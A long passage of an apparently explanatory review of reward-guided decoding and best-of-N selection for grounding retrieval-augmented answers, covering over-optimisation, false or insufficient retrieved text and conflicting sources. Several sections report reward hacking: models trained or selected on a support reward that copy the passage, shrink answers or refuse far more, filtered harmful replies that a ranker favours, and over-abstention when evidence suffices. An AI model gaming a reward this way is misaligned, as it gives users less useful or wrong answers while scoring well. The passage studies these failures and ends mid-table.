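The second term is a reward for every token, weighted by γ. A token's reward is high if its row in W points in the same direction as the evidence vector. This requires the segment vectors to be compatible with the base model's internal vectors.

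With Qwen3-8B, the share of factually unsupported claims was 32.6% for standard RAG, 22.9% for the best competing method and 15.7% for GuarantRAG. With Qwen3-14B, GuarantRAG reduced it from 30.4% to 13.2%. Average performance over the five question sets rose from 60.0 to 73.0 with the smaller model. (The paper prints 74.0, but its five scores average 73.0.) In tests that removed one component at a time, controlling the length of the evidence model's answer contributed most, while DPO and combining the answers contributed about equally, so the overall improvement does not show what decoding alone can achieve. The main experiments did not include CAD, ECD, CFB or Grounded Decoding.

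*GRAD* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, ACL 2026) keeps the generator fixed and combines several small guidance terms at each token. One term is meant to provide the benefits of a larger model, another adapts the output to a subject area, and a third corrects for the position of passages in the input. The system adjusts the combination to the task and suppresses terms that would make the output worse. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy on public tests and in private settings without labelled examples. The positional term could help with evidence in the middle of a long input, but higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that more statements are supported.

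### Invented details that the comparison misses

Comparing predictions works best when an unsupported token competes with a supported one, as "1985" does with "1987". Many unsupported additions have no such competitor. For example, a model might write "The firm dates from 1987 and, thanks to its pressure gauges, has 400 employees" when the passage gives the date and the number of employees but not the reason for that number. If "thanks to" is equally likely with and without the passage, CAD gives it a reward of zero. A neutral wording would probably get a reward near zero too, so CAD would barely change the base model's preference between the two.

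Grounded Decoding has a similar weakness. Its documents-only run uses the same model, with the same stored knowledge and phrasing tendencies, so both predictions may give a high probability to the invented link. CFB gives the link no bonus but does not penalise it.

A supported word can also become part of an unsupported claim. The Tarnbrook passage says that the firm makes gauges in Leeds, but not where it was founded. If a model writes "The firm was founded in", the passage might raise the probability of "Leeds" from 0.02 to 0.60. The reward is then 3.4, more than twice the reward for "1987" in the first example. CFB would also make this unsupported claim more likely by giving "Leeds" a bonus, and Grounded Decoding probably would too.

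Most of the tests above can't detect such errors, because their answers are only a few words long. In longer outputs, some invented claims remain. Across 200 outputs, half of them summaries, GPT-4o counted an average of 0.67 hallucinations per output with token-aware CFB and 1.24 with CAD. When a passage lacked the answer and the instruction was to reply "unknown", factorized contrastive decoding raised the share of "unknown" replies only from 44.1% to 50.0%. An entailment classifier that reads the finished sentence is more likely to catch the claim about Leeds.

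## Choosing among drafts, and the effect of pushing the reward too far

Most scorers work best on complete statements, so *best-of-N* scores only finished drafts. The base model samples N drafts, the scorer gives each one a reward, and the program returns the draft with the highest reward. The method doesn't need access to the logits, so it also works with commercial models whose providers return only text.

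The scorer no longer has to predict how a beginning such as "The firm was" will continue. But the program can only return a draft the base model has written. If every draft names an invented founder for Tarnbrook Instruments, the answer will too, unless the program can decline to answer.

### What extra drafts add

Suppose 20% of the drafts for a question are fully supported, and that a yes-or-no scorer accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 18 supported ones and 8 unsupported ones, so 69% of the accepted drafts are supported. The program returns one accepted draft at random, or nothing if the scorer rejects them all.

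| Drafts | Chance that at least one is supported | Chance that the scorer accepts at least one | Share of returned answers that are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 4 | 59% | 70% | 69% |
| 16 | 97% | 99% | 69% |

With 16 drafts instead of 4, the program almost always has an answer to return, but that answer is no more reliable. The 16 drafts nearly always include a supported one, but the scorer also accepts unsupported drafts and cannot distinguish them from it.

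The 69% depends on the question as well as the scorer. The scorer accepts 90% of supported drafts and 10% of unsupported ones, so acceptance raises the odds that a draft is supported ninefold, from 1:4 to 9:4. On a harder question, where only 2% of drafts are supported, the same scorer accepts at least one of 16 drafts 86% of the time, but only 16% of the returned answers are supported, and users see no difference between the two cases.

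Drafts from the same model also tend to repeat its errors. In the persistent errors that Chen and colleagues measured, the supported token had a probability of roughly 0.4%. At that rate, at least one of sixteen drafts would include the token about 6% of the time, and it would take about 170 drafts to have an even chance of including it. A token-level reward can promote such a token directly if the token is on the shortlist.

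### Choosing one sentence at a time

Best-of-N also wastes good sentences, because it keeps or discards each draft as a whole. Suppose an answer has five sentences, each with an independent 70% chance of being supported, and the scorer makes no mistakes. Only 17% of complete drafts are fully supported, so five drafts include at least one of these 60% of the time. If the program instead samples five versions of each sentence and keeps a supported one before moving on, it produces a fully supported answer 99% of the time. Both methods generate 25 sentences.

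In *Self-RAG*, the best-known system of this kind for RAG, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to insert *reflection tokens* into their text. These are special tokens that record a judgement. One kind calls for a search. When the search returns several passages, the model writes a candidate for the next sentence from each one. It then scores the candidates itself, using three other kinds of token to rate whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the sentence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

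To teach it these judgements, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each kind. A second Llama model learned to reproduce the labels and inserted them into 150,000 training examples.

During generation, the score of a candidate sentence is

score = p(sentence) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

where p is the model's probability for the sentence. Each rating is the probability of the best possible reflection token divided by the total for all tokens of that kind. If the model gives "fully supported" a probability of 0.6, "partially supported" 0.3 and "no support" 0.1, the support rating is 0.6. A sentence that adds an invented founder might get only 0.2. The lower rating costs it 0.4 points, which it could still make up by scoring well on the other terms. An operator who wants a stricter rule can discard every sentence that the model labels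 "no support".

The program keeps the two best partial answers after each sentence and returns the better one at the end. The table compares it with ordinary RAG on biographies and on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers.

| System | FActScore of biographies | ASQA, correctness | ASQA, citation precision | ASQA, citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.0 | 15.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
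| Llama 2 7B, tuned on the same examples without reflection tokens | 78.2 | 31.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT | – | 40.7 | 65.1 | 76.6 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 81.2 | 30.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 80.2 | 31.7 | 70.3 | 71.3 |

The biographies improved by 3 points over the model tuned on the same examples, while correctness on ASQA hardly changed. Much of the large gain in citations probably comes from the design, in which each sentence comes from a single passage that can serve as its citation. These figures also reflect both training and selection. A more direct test of selection removed only the support rating from the score, which lowered the results on 150 ASQA questions.

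Raising the weight on support improved citation precision further but lowered MAUVE, an automatic measure of fluency. Asai and colleagues explain that longer and more fluent answers often contain more claims that the citations do not fully support. The 7-billion-parameter model sometimes scored higher on factual precision than the larger one because it tended to write shorter answers.

Selection can work on pieces smaller than a sentence. *Lookback Lens* (2024) describes a method that samples several short chunks of text and rates them with a small classifier, based on how much attention the model gives to the source relative to its own recent words. The classifier cannot compare candidates for a single next token, because they all come from the same attention pattern. According to *COMPASS* (2025), the method reduced hallucinations in XSum summaries by 9.6%. Attention is an incomplete sign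 of support, though, because Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2 had usually attended to the right part of the source even when it made an error.

*SelfCite* (2025) applies best-of-N to the citations alone. The model samples several sets of citations for a statement it has already written. The reward is the statement's log-probability given only the cited text, minus its log-probability given the rest of the source. This finds the passage that the statement depends on most. The method cannot repair an unsupported statement, because it changes only the citations.

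### When more drafts make the answer worse

The yes-or-no scorer in the first example levels off at 69%. A scorer that returns a finer score can do worse, because best-of-N always picks the draft with the highest score, and the scorer may give its highest scores to the drafts it overrates most. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item's value the most.

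Suppose a scorer overrates long drafts that copy the passage and then add an invented detail, so that only 20% of the drafts in the top 2% of scores are fully supported. Of the next 28% of drafts, 80% are supported, and of the bottom 70%, 10% are. A single draft has a 2% chance of falling in the top 2%, but the highest-scoring of 64 drafts has a 73% chance.

| Drafts | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
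|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score percentile of the chosen draft | 50 | 80 | 90 | 94 | 98 | 99.6 |
| Share of chosen drafts that are supported | 30% | 59% | 67% | 63% | 36% | 20% |

The reward keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, but support peaks at nine drafts. With 256 drafts, the chosen answer is less likely to be supported than a single draft chosen without a scorer. This is *over-optimisation*, in which raising an imperfect reward too far stops improving the quality it is meant to measure, or makes that quality worse.

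Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, formally define the effect of pushing the reward too far, which they call reward hacking. They consider any selection method in which increasing a setting, such as the number of drafts, raises the average reward and moves the output further from the base model's normal behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of that setting, called the *hacking threshold*, true quality falls while the reward still rises.

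Let q(u) be the true quality of drafts at score percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. All N drafts fall below u with probability uᴺ, so the average quality of the chosen draft is

V(N) = ∫ q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

Khalaf and colleagues state that quality (V) rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more careful version, in which V cannot switch between rising and falling more often than q does. The difference matters if q changes direction more than once. Suppose the facts are supported in 10% of drafts that score below the median, 90% of those between the median and the 90th percentile, 20% of those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and all of those above that. The highest-scoring draft is then supported 61% of the time with three drafts, 25% with 30 and 71% with 1,000.

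As N grows, V approaches the quality of the highest-scoring drafts. If those drafts are no better than average, but choosing among some number of drafts gives a higher V than taking just one, then V must rise and later fall. If q never falls as the score rises, extra drafts never lower V.

Gui and colleagues also show which kinds of scoring error make the chosen draft's quality fall. In their basic model, a draft's score is its true quality plus an independent random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that a very high score remains good evidence of quality, and the chosen draft's quality keeps rising. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often, quality levels off. If enormous errors are more common still, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and quality returns to the average. Even bell-curve errors can make the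 chosen draft worse, on average, than one picked at random if they are largest for the worst drafts.

Limiting scores to a range from 0 to 1, as entailment classifiers do, does not prevent best-of-N from pushing the reward too far. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so it picks the same draft under any rescaling that keeps that order.

### Finding where to stop

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the peak directly. It needs a sample of drafts with both the scorer's rewards and true quality scores, which could come from people or from a more expensive judge. The program converts the rewards to percentiles and finds the N for which

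∫ q(u) · (1 + N ln u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0

The left side is the rate at which average quality changes as N grows. The factor 1 + N ln u is negative for lower-scoring drafts, which the program chooses less often as N grows, and positive for higher-scoring ones. Average quality peaks when the gains and losses from this shift cancel. In the example with the overrated drafts, the solution is 8.99, which HedgeTune rounds to 9.

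The same method can set the temperature of *soft best-of-N*, which picks a draft at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). At λ = 0 the reward has no effect, and a very high λ gives ordinary best-of-N. λ is best set where a higher score percentile no longer goes with higher true quality among the drafts the method chooses. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of drafts from a Poisson distribution and adding one. The chosen draft then follows a distribution very close to p(y) × exp(w × r(y)), the ideal that token-level methods try to approximate.

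One controlled test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a scorer that was wrong only about the top 5%. From about 50 drafts on, a well-chosen λ gave roughly 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N. A second test used small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, whose scores stood in for true quality, and covered 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. In some runs true quality rose and then fell, and HedgeTune's approach found the peak. In runs where the small model's scores always conflicted with true quality, the best choice was to ignore them.

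People would have to produce the true scores for support by checking drafts against the retrieved text. If the scorer's worst errors are in the top 2% of scores, a sample of 100 labelled drafts contains only about two drafts from that range. Gui and colleagues prove a related limit, that a test with N drafts provides little information about errors confined to much less than the top 1/N of scores. A system that looks safe when tested with 8 drafts can therefore still fail with 200.

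Their own tests suggest that such failures are uncommon at moderate values of N. The tests used public data with 32 responses per prompt and covered 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions were in code generation. With one reward model, correctness peaked at two responses and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, correctness fell from the second response on.

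In the six bad combinations, choosing a cap on N using half of the data raised correctness on the other half by 9.2 points, compared with always using 32 responses. The reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses predicted these failures about as well as the special test of its highest scores. None of the five tasks measured support, so the results don't show how often a support scorer would fail in this way.

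*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example of such an error. A reward model ranked one response to a mathematics problem above 99.8% of all scored responses. The response was long and had many steps, but it ended without the right answer or the required format. The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty for responses unlike the good ones in the training data, and it lowered this response's score.

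### A filter followed by a ranking

A RAG system may use two scorers, one to reject unsupported drafts and another to choose the most helpful of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the scorers' errors can combine. The first scorer lets through a few drafts it should reject, and the second may then give the highest scores to those drafts.

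In the first example, 69% of the drafts that pass the filter are supported. If the second scorer rewards detail so heavily that it always ranks an unsupported draft above a supported one, the returned answer is supported only when no unsupported draft has passed. With 4 drafts, 59% of the returned answers are supported, and with 16 only 26% are. A second scorer that always ranked supported drafts higher would raise the figure for 16 drafts to 97%.

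Wachi and colleagues prove that if the bad drafts that pass the filter are sufficiently over-represented among the highest-ranked drafts, the probability of returning a bad one approaches 1 as N grows. This can happen even when the filter lets very few bad drafts through and both scorers are accurate on average.

One experiment applied the same two steps, filtering and ranking, to harmful replies, which are a different problem from unsupported facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 replies to each of 714 prompts designed to draw out harmful content. When one reward model ranked the drafts, the share of returned replies that passed the filter but were harmful according to a separate classifier rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model and the same drafts and filter, it fell from 9.1% to 6.8%.

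They also tried a method that limits how strongly the ranking can favour any draft. It keeps a bad second scorer from making the results much worse, but it can't remove drafts that the filter has wrongly accepted. With the better reward model, 8.7% of the replies it returned were harmful, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N.

### Copied, short and evasive answers

Over-optimising a reward for support can make answers less useful without making them false. An answer can earn a high score by copying the passage, saying very little or leaving out what the user asked about. If someone asks who founded Tarnbrook Instruments, the reply "Tarnbrook Instruments makes pressure gauges in Leeds" may be fully supported by the passage, but it doesn't answer the question.

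Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how much copying pays. In responses from RAGTruth, people had marked 1.9% of the copied sentences as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those that the models had worded themselves. If c is the share of copied sentences, the expected share of supported sentences is

87.8% + c × (98.1% − 87.8%)

Answers with no copied sentences average 87.8%, and answers consisting only of copied sentences average 98.1%, although the model has become no better at describing the passage in its own words. Pham and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each question from four models on four datasets. Among answers to the same question, those that copied more got higher rewards in every combination of model and dataset. Best-of-N with this reward would therefore tend to pick the answers that copy most.

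They also trained models on the reward, which can optimise it much further than choosing among drafts can. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. The second penalty, for departing from the original model, is a common defence against over-optimisation.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
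| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward, with penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Reward, with penalty for departing from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |

Both penalties stopped the rise in copying but led to more refusals and more sentences that the question alone would support, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Pham and colleagues instead give credit only to sentences that the model has worded itself, that say more than the question and that the passages support. They tested this rule in training, but a program could apply the same three checks to drafts.

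Copying is sometimes desirable. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* treats it as the goal, because responses in RAGTruth that copied more contained fewer unsupported statements. A nurse who needs the exact wording of a guideline may also prefer a quotation. Copying works less well when an answer has to combine several passages, or when the highest-scoring sentence does not address the question.

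The reward formula affects which shortcut raises the score. Like FActScore, the share of claims that are supported, S / T, lets very short answers score well. An alternative, S / (1 + T), favours longer answers because it gives 0.50 for one supported claim out of one and 0.91 for ten out of ten. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with a reward that includes this formula and found that 36% of its biographies contained supported claims that had nothing to do with the request. Another method, built for short questions, reduced long answers to a single word. These methods checked claims against outside evidence instead of passages in the model's input, but the incentive is the same.

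Adding a reward for relevance can help. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), answers from a model rewarded only for factual precision won 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers. Adding a relevance reward raised this to 54.4%, and precision was still 23.1 points higher than the original model's.

A scorer that penalises only contradictions can reward a model for answering without evidence. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports faithfulness of 0.893 to 0.902 for systems that retrieved documents and 0.978 for the same model without retrieval, which had no documents to contradict. Such a scorer also favours evasive answers, because they make few claims that a passage could contradict.

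### Precision against coverage

A support reward measures *precision*, the share of an answer's statements that are supported, but not *coverage*, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) compared training on samples chosen only for their citations with training on samples chosen only for correct content. Choosing samples for citations improved the citations in long answers, but the answers left out more of the correct content. Training on the samples chosen for content produced longer answers with more correct content and worse citations.

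The clearest measurements of this trade-off during decoding concern images, not retrieved text. Mañas, D’Oro and colleagues, in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, used two separate rewards to guide models that describe pictures. A trained reward model gives higher scores to captions without invented objects. The other reward uses an object detector to list what is in the picture and estimates how much of the list the caption mentions. The combined score is

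score = w × precision reward + (1 − w) × coverage reward

The program samples 30 candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the highest score before moving on to the next sentence. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of pictures. "Invented" is the percentage of objects mentioned in the caption that are not in the picture, and "covered" is the percentage of objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

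| Decoding | COCO, invented | COCO, covered | AMBER, invented | AMBER, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no reward | 15.1 | 81.3 | 7.6 | 49.3 |
| w = 1 (precision only) | 4.5 | 76.0 | 3.4 | 52.4 |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3 | 78.6 | 4.4 | 60.8 |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7 | 81.6 | 6.5 | 63.8 |
| w = 0 (coverage only) | 24.2 | 85.2 | 14.8 | 64.3 |

Among the guided captions, each gain in coverage came with more invented objects. But guided captions can still beat greedy ones on both measures. At w = 0.25 on COCO, the share of invented objects was about half that of greedy decoding, and coverage was slightly better. On AMBER, the precision reward alone improved both measures. The guided captions were also a little longer than the greedy ones, so the model did not avoid errors by writing less.

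Choosing sentence by sentence was much more efficient than best-of-N over whole captions. Mañas and colleagues got fewer invented objects with five candidates per sentence than with 30 complete captions. Greedy decoding took 1.35 seconds per picture, compared with 6.8 seconds for ten candidates per sentence and 14.8 seconds for thirty.

A weaker scorer made the trade-off worse. The supplement to *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* describes a version that replaced the trained precision model with SigLIP, a general model that compares images with text. At w = 1 on COCO, 7.2% of the mentioned objects were invented and the captions covered 73.7% of the real ones, both worse than with the trained model.

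A coverage reward is harder to build for RAG than for image captioning. An object detector can list what a picture contains, and a detailed caption should mention most of it. Retrieved passages usually contain many facts that the user did not ask for, so the scorer would first have to identify which ones the answer should include.

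## When the retrieved text is wrong, incomplete or contradictory

A support reward compares an answer only with the retrieved text. If the text is false, the reward favours a false answer. If the text lacks the answer, every informative reply is unsupported. If two passages disagree, the answers from both are supported. A more accurate scorer does not solve these problems, and it does more harm when the text is false because it favours the false answer more reliably.

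### False text

Suppose a misprint in the Tarnbrook passage gives the year as 1978 instead of 1987. The model learned the right year in training, so even with the passage in its input, it gives "1987" a probability of 40% and "1978" 60%. A good classifier might give a 10% probability that the passage supports "1987" and a 90% probability that it supports "1978". If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and the reward weight is 1, the probability of generating the true year falls from 40% to 7%.

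Models often adopt false text even without a reward. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested this with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Only these questions count towards the *parametric override rate*:

override rate = (questions answered correctly without documents but incorrectly with them) / (questions answered correctly without documents)

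Each question then came with three passages. The clean ones were from Wikipedia, and the false ones were written by Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to contradict the right answer plausibly.

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| Two clean, one false | 0.419 | 0.479 |
| One clean, two false | 0.459 | 0.583 |
| Three false | 0.568 | 0.563 |

In one example, a model gave the number of neurons in the human brain as about 86 billion when it had no documents, and as 97 billion when it was given two or three false passages.

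The clean figures probably don't show that accurate documents make GPT-4o abandon more than a third of its correct answers. A keyword search selected the clean passages, each was cut to its first three or four sentences, and nobody checked that the remaining text contained the answer. The grading also counted any response that didn't state the right fact as incorrect, so "The passages do not say" raised the override rate as much as a false answer did.

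The paper's confidence scores suggest that this happened often. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each response from 0 (uncertain or hedged) to 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's incorrect responses scored 1.607 points higher on average with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since no score exceeds 2, the clean average was at most 0.393. The clean override rate corresponds to 28 of 74 questions, so at least 17 of those 28 responses scored 0. By the same arithmetic, the number of incorrect responses scoring above 0 rose from at most 11 with clean passages to at least 34 with false ones. The 19-percentage-point difference between the two override rates therefore understates how much the false passages misled GPT-4o.

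Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they chose facts that it stated correctly when asked in three different wordings, then supplied a text that replaced the true answer with a false one. Greedy decoding gave the true answer only 1% to 5% of the time. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which amplifies the effect of the text, gave it less than 1% of the time. When the text named Lyon as the capital of France, all four models answered "Lyon", although they answered "Paris" without the text.

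A negative CAD weight moves the prediction back towards stored knowledge, but no fixed weight works for both true and false text. At a weight of −1, which removes the text's influence, Llama-3-8B resisted 92% of the false texts but used only 2% of the true texts that could have corrected it. At −0.25, it resisted 18% of the false texts and used 71% of the true ones.

Jiang and colleagues therefore choose the weight separately for each token. It is positive if the model's top token has a higher probability with the text than without it, and negative otherwise. This raised the share of true answers to between 16% and 33% when the supplied text was false. But it also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions, where the supplied text was right, from 60% to 48%, so a model's confidence is evidently a poor guide to which source is right.

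### Text that does not contain the answer

The original Tarnbrook passage does not name a founder, so if a user asks who founded the firm, a strict scorer accepts only refusals and statements about something else. But the scorer may also accept those replies when the text contains the answer. A reward for abstaining therefore has to depend on whether the text contains enough information to answer the question.

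*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines text as sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer to the question from the information it contains. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, and sufficient text can still be false. Text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

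Relevant text can also be insufficient to answer a question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room that the "404" web error was named after. A passage explaining what causes the error is on topic but does not name the laboratory.

To judge automatically whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer a question, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro list the smaller questions it would need to resolve, answer them one at a time, and then give a verdict. Its verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. An entailment model's verdicts matched on 83%, even though it also received the reference answer.

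People had labelled the text as insufficient in 52 of these examples. The table shows what five models did with them.

| Model | Abstained | Answered correctly | Answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 9.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 55.8% | 9.6% | 34.6% |

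The models answered between 27% and 50% of the time, and most of those answers were wrong for every model except GPT-4o. Each example accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Supplying documents can make a model less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Some of that drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But Gemma's rate of wrong answers was 10% with no text and 66% with insufficient text, according to Rashtchian and Juan. The questions with insufficient text may have been harder, which would explain part of the difference.

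Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would discard some correct answers. On larger question sets, leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some of these answers came from training, some were guesses from a short list of possibilities, and others combined a partial explanation in the text with information from training. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the judgment of whether the text was sufficient with the model's confidence in its own answer, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. This raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points on the questions the system answered.

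Newer models abstain even less in some settings. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, let models search an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages after removing the passages that contained the answer. On Natural Questions, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 0.4% of the time, answered correctly from stored knowledge 41.6% of the time, and gave an answer graded as wrong 52.9% of the time. (The wrong figure is an upper limit, because the grading relied on matching words.)

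Instructing Opus 5.5 to reply "unknown" when it lacked supporting evidence raised its abstention rate to 21.4%. Correct answers fell to 22.2%, while wrong ones fell only to 50.6%. The instruction therefore mostly suppressed true answers that lacked support. This is an improvement if every answer must have a supporting source, but it is worse for a user who only wants the right answer.

Chandradevan and colleagues also replaced irrelevant search results with a message that the search had found nothing reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5's abstention rate on Natural Questions rose from 16% to 34%, and to 70% when the message also suggested trying another search or answering "unknown". Opus 5.5 still abstained only about 5% of the time with the longer message.

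In these tests the experimenters knew which questions had no answer in the index, but a working system would have to detect this. When a language model judged the passages instead, it triggered the message for 61% to 71% of unanswerable questions, but also for 28% to 36% of answerable ones. Models can also abstain too often without such a message. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports an over-abstention rate of 0.259 for Claude Sonnet 4 when the evidence was sufficient, the highest in its comparison.

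Rewarding only correct answers does not teach a model when to abstain. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer from supporting text, which was sometimes mixed with conflicting passages. The model reached 66% accuracy but still answered every question when they removed the supporting text. After they added training examples in which the same questions appeared without support and the reply was "Insufficient information", the model stopped answering unsupported questions and kept the same accuracy. Training only on the refusals made it refuse every question. A decoding reward also has to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

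A system can also search again before it abstains. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that splits a complex request into parts and repeats its searches until it has enough text to answer.

### Passages that disagree

Suppose one passage dates Tarnbrook Instruments to 1987 and another to 1985. A scorer that takes the highest support score from any passage gives both years a score near 1. A scorer that also subtracts the highest contradiction score gives both a score near 0. In both cases the reward favors neither year, so the choice between them depends on the base model's probabilities.

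When retrieved passages disagree, the best answer may be "One source gives 1987 and another gives 1985." A scorer has to check both passages together to accept that answer, as it does for any claim that rests on several passages. Chen and colleagues' study of claim filtering describes a conservative rule that rejects a claim if any sentence in the source contradicts it. Under that rule, a true claim is rejected if even one false passage contradicts it.

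Retrieved sources often disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions. Sources can disagree without being wrong. For example, two passages may give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because they describe different years, and an answer that includes the dates removes the conflict.

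FActScore and similar measures miss such conflicts because they treat all the documents as one source. Liu and colleagues instead compare every claim with each document separately and calculate

conflict ratio = contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

For "The firm dates from 1987", the ratio is 1/2. They also report the share of claims with both supporting and contradicting documents. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so a sentence that presents both views may not be marked as contested.

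On 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, 51.3% of GPT-5.4-Mini's claims were contested in this sense. With the strongest instruction to give a balanced answer, the share fell only to 50.2%, and for Qwen3-32B it rose from 53.9% to 55.8%. A low conflict ratio could be an additional reward, but it would not show which source is right.

### Choosing a source according to the request

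*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) proposes Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), which favours either the retrieved text or the model's stored knowledge, depending on what the user asked for. In *strict mode*, the user asks for an answer based only on the text. In *truth mode*, the user asks for the correct answer and warns that the text may be misleading.

IGD runs the same model in three ways. The first run receives the user's full prompt, the second is told to follow the most relevant snippet of the retrieved text, and the third answers without the text. IGD averages the third run's predictions over three differently worded prompts.

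The first stage compares two short answers, one from the snippet and one from stored knowledge. IGD returns the stored answer immediately if all of these conditions hold:

- The two answers differ.
- The stored answer is reasonably consistent across the three prompts.
- Without the text, the model finds the stored answer at least three times as likely as the snippet's answer, after adjusting for length.
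- With the user's full prompt, the stored answer is at least as likely as the snippet's answer.

Otherwise, IGD writes the answer token by token, using

log p(new) = log p(full prompt) + λ × [log p(snippet) − log p(no text)] + constant

A positive λ shifts the prediction towards the snippet, and a negative λ shifts it towards the model's stored knowledge. When the runs with and without the snippet agree, IGD leaves the prediction almost unchanged. When they disagree, it sets the sign of λ based on the mode and on how sharply each run concentrates its probability on a few tokens. It then reduces the size of λ if the favoured source seems unreliable, for example because the snippet does not clearly support the answer produced with it.

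The mode sets the starting odds in favour of the text at 9 to 1 in strict mode and 3 to 7 in truth mode. IGD multiplies these odds by the ratio of the snippet run's confidence to the no-text run's confidence. In truth mode, the snippet run's confidence must therefore be more than 2.3 times the no-text run's before IGD favours the text.

In the misprint example, the model given the full prompt assigns a probability of 40% to the true year, "1987", and 60% to the misprint, "1978". Suppose the snippet run gives "1978" 95% and the no-text run gives "1987" 95%. If the maximum weight is 1 and both sources seem fully reliable, λ is 0.8 in strict mode and −0.4 in truth mode. The probability of "1987" then falls to 0.6% in strict mode and rises to 88% in truth mode, so the two modes favor different answers.

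Jin and colleagues tested IGD on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three question sets came with correct text and three with text that contradicted the true answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-32B. When the text is false, the true answer counts as correct in truth mode, and the answer in the text counts as correct in strict mode.

| Question set | Text | No text | Truth mode, ordinary RAG | Truth mode, IGD | Strict mode, ordinary RAG | Strict mode, IGD |
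|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
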